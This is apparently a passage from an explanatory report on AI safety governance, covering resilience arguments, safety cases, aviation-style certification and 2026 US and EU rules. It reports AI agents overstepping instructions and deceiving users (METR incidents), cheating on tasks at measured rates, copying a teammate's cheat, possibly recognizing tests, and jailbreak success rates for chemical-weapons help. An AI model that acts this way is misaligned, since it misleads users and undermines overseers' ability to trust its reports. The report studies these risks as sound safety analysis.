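The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic about ordinary safeguards. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that resilience should be the main approach to catastrophic risks from AI, and that drastic measures based on fear of uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters worse. According to a summary of the paper, the controls they favour include auditing, monitoring, fail-safes, circuit breakers and least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires.

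They argue in part that organizations adopt AI slowly, especially where safety is at stake, which would give people time to find problems while AI's role is still small. They also distrust any defence that depends on keeping powerful models out of the wrong hands. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* calls that approach brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. If a dangerous model leaks, that single defence has failed, but a bank's fraud checks and a hospital's backups still work.

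METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gives this view some support. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found 25 incidents in which an agent both overstepped its instructions and deceived someone. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. But no agent in the collected incidents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident. This holds only if companies do the monitoring and agents do not tamper with the logs.

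One weakness of the resilience argument is that Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and don't estimate probabilities. For safety, the unlikely outcomes matter most. The median flight on a first-generation jet landed safely, although those jets had about 60 times as many fatal crashes per flight as the latest generation. Even if AI will probably be manageable, the remaining risk could be one that no aviation regulator would accept.

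Critics also doubt that society's past recoveries are a good guide. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts some of the points about benchmarks and slow adoption but argues that AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. Slow adoption also protects less against misuse than against job losses, since a criminal doesn't have to reorganize a company before using a new model. Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument about misuse. They argue that society can become resilient enough, but only if policymakers invest heavily in resilience. Otherwise, they say, events will force policymakers into more onerous and less effective measures.

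The resilience argument is fairly convincing for frequent, visible harms such as fraud and bad code, because people can learn from early cases and repair the damage. It is much less convincing for a harm that is irreversible the first time it happens.

### Safety cases for frontier models

If limits on an agent are not enough, a developer needs evidence about the model itself. Several AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute have turned to safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. The developer chooses the argument and has to persuade a reviewer that it holds, whereas DO-178C prescribes a list of objectives.

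One common kind for AI is an inability argument. For cyberattacks, it might have these steps:

1. A serious attack requires certain skills, such as finding an unknown flaw in well-protected software.
2. The model failed a set of test tasks that need those skills.
3. The testers got the best performance the model is capable of.
4. Therefore the model can't give attackers serious help.

The test results support only the second step. The developer also has to show that the tasks are good substitutes for real attacks and that a more skilful user couldn't get more out of the model. Feakins and colleagues found a published framework that gave evidence for the claim of "no risk of novel Cyberattack" but no argument connecting the two.

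Once a model has the skills for misuse, its developer can no longer rely on an inability argument and has to argue that safeguards will prevent misuse. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security startup Gray Swan, shows how hard that can be. In its tests, 1.4% of single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. A shutdown valve that failed on 1.4% of demands would qualify for SIL 1, but that grade is for valves that face less than one demand a year, and someone trying to misuse a model can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, 50 attempts would give a 51% chance of at least one success. The true figure could be lower because attempts resemble one another.

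Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, have a more basic objection, which is that developers mostly begin frontier safety cases with a finished model and assess whether it is safe to release. Safety engineers begin a safety case before they build the system and update it until the system is retired. They first identify the hazards, then record how each design decision reduces them. Feakins and colleagues compare this to an aircraft engine, which is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development. Test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. For a language model, earlier evidence might include a decision to leave information about biological weapons out of the training data.

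Feakins and colleagues write that safety cases can become "paper safety", documents that exist only to approve a decision already made. Fusani and Lami reported something similar about the paperwork for conventional software standards. To prevent this, Feakins and colleagues propose tying each claim to a continuing assessment of risk.

However, better methods would probably not be enough. An engine designer knows roughly how a thicker blade changes the chance that it breaks, but AI developers have no comparable way to predict how a training decision changes the chance that a model deceives its users, so a record of their decisions would be weaker evidence. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Westover (2026) says that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough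 to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgments while under heavy pressure to approve, and companies could carry on as before with the reviewers' approval.

Westover also points out that a decision about release can come too late. If a company's security is poor, someone could steal its methods before it has released or even built a dangerous model. Conventional safety cases at least partly address this because they start early in development, and Feakins and colleagues want AI safety cases to do the same.

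### What certification relies on

Whatever form the argument takes, certification as aviation and process plants practise it relies on five things that general-purpose AI has only in part.

A certificate for software strictly needs only a fixed version, and each released model can have fixed weights. But a new version arrives long before anyone has much experience with the old one. Gray Swan dates five of its model reports between 10 and 18 November 2026, whereas big changes in airliner design come 10 or 20 years apart. An agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, tools and any stored notes, which its users can change without changing the weights.

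General-purpose AI has no single stated use for a safety case to cover. A hospital could still write a safety case for using a model to draft appointment letters. A certificate based on that case would apply to the hospital's product, not to the model, much as the FAA certifies whole aircraft.

A general-purpose AI system may not have a known safe state. Ending the reply is usually safe for a chatbot, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records to a new database may leave both copies unusable. Withdrawing a model is a separate problem. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can switch everyone back to an earlier version, as Airbus did with the A320's software, but it can't recall copies of weights it has published.

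Airline accident investigators have legal powers and flight recorders. Most public knowledge about AI agents comes from volunteers, evaluators with limited access, and the developers themselves. Many agents keep a full log of what they did on every run, which is good material for an investigation, but no investigative body can demand those logs after an incident and publish its findings.

The FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft, but the outside evaluators that AI companies invite in usually have no such power. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, David Karpf (2026), a critic of self-regulation, compares these evaluators unfavourably with bank regulators, who he argues have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the independent evaluator that OpenAI has proposed could not block a release, whereas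 Anthropic's plan from June, modelled on the FAA, would let the government block or reverse one. The institute adds that most of what such a system needs, including the thresholds and the organizations to do the assessing, does not yet exist.

### Measured rates of misbehaviour

Gray Swan also measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, according to Faisal, and each variant runs five times. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Scores for 20 models ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

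These rates are equivalent to 8,000 and 628,000 cheats per million runs, compared with 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights for generation 4 airliners. The gap is a poor measure of relative danger, because cheating on a task seldom hurts anyone and Gray Swan presumably chose scenarios in which an agent had an opportunity to cheat. A fairer airline figure would count every time an autopilot did something the crew didn't want.

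Cheating matters for safety mainly because it indicates how reliably a model stays within its instructions when breaking them would be easier. The harm depends on what the agent can access. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the institute's warning that the consequences could grow even if the cheating rate stays constant, because more capable models could find methods that are more harmful and harder to detect.

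Published rates of cheating may also be too low. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) searches records of its tests with an automated monitor that can miss cheating, and calls its results lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each successful cheat it reported, but warns that the tool it used to find them may have missed others.

A developer can use the 3/*n* rule from flight-software testing to work out how many clean runs it would need. With 95% confidence, 300 runs without cheating show that the rate of cheating is below about 1 in 100, and 3,000 show that it is below 1 in 1,000. If each run lasts an hour, matching aviation's limit for a "major" failure (1 in 100,000 hours) takes 300,000 clean runs, which 1,000 copies of a model could finish in less than two weeks.

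None of the 20 models could pass such a test at present. Even the best one, if it really cheats in 0.8% of runs, has only about a 9% chance of completing 300 runs without cheating. That 0.8% figure is also uncertain. For comparison, Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%.

A bigger problem is finding enough different situations. Running the same 25 scenarios 12,000 times each would produce 300,000 runs but cover only 25 situations. If the scenarios were a random sample of real tasks and a model never cheated in any of them, it could still be prone to cheating in up to about 12% of tasks (3 divided by 25). Real tasks are also far more varied than any sample a testing company can write.

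The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the tested system and its use stay the same. In Vaid's experiments, agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no record of anyone's work, compared with 32% of agents that had earlier seen only an empty record. A thousand clean runs by agents working alone would therefore not support any claim about the same agents in a team.

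Test results for one version of a model also can't be assumed to hold for the next. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs, more than three times as often as Opus 5.5, but a developer can't know that the newer version is better without repeating the tests. Unlike a relief valve, a model may also recognize that it is being tested, in which case its clean runs may not show how it behaves in actual use.

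Gray Swan's independence has limits too, because it sells private evaluations to AI developers. It does pay for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

### Rules for general-purpose AI in late 2026

An airliner must meet stated requirements before it may carry paying passengers. A law for AI could similarly require a model to achieve a specified result before release. It could instead require companies to assess the risks and disclose what they find, or let a regulator block releases case by case.

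| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Can the government stop a release? | What the model or developer must satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Yes, by restricting market access | Assess and reduce serious risks; no figure for acceptable risk |
| US framework under the June order | Voluntary | Not under the order itself | Early government access; no published pass mark |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No | Internal controls, audits and board oversight |
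| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Yes | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Yes | Regulator's approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes | Government evaluators inside companies; possible limits on capability growth |
| Amodei's principles | Proposal | Yes | No "unacceptable risk"; a waiting period |

The EU has the strongest powers now in force. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). These powers let the Commission act against a provider that handles risk badly, but they don't set a limit in advance on how much risk is acceptable.

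American rules in force focus on disclosure. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York require developers to publish a safety framework, test their frontier models and report the results. A federal executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. A company can't design a model to meet licence conditions it doesn't know, and in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework,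 according to The Information.

In September, six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make it binding. An audit can show whether a company follows its own procedures, but a company with lax procedures could still pass.

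In early December, Congress was considering three major AI proposals. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act comes closest to aviation certification because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, though its strictness would depend on the standard the regulator applied. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

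In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a legal power to block dangerous releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His later *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) expands this into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators based inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. According to the details quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), companies would have to assess a new frontier model when they start training it and again when they start using it internally, and they would have to disclose serious incidents. These requirements would partly meet Feakins and colleagues' demand for pre-release evidence. Government agencies or licensed organizations would also test the models.

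Under these principles, the government could block training, internal use or release if a model posed an "unacceptable risk to the public". The principles set no numerical threshold for that risk. Lifland supports the power but thinks contested judgments are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. The principles do give one figure, a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to build its successors. The wait would give evaluators time to find problems, but a developer could comply with it without showing that the model is safe.

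Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they have complied with the rules (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Liability gives a company a reason to look for hazards that the regulator missed. It works less well for harms too large for the company to pay for.
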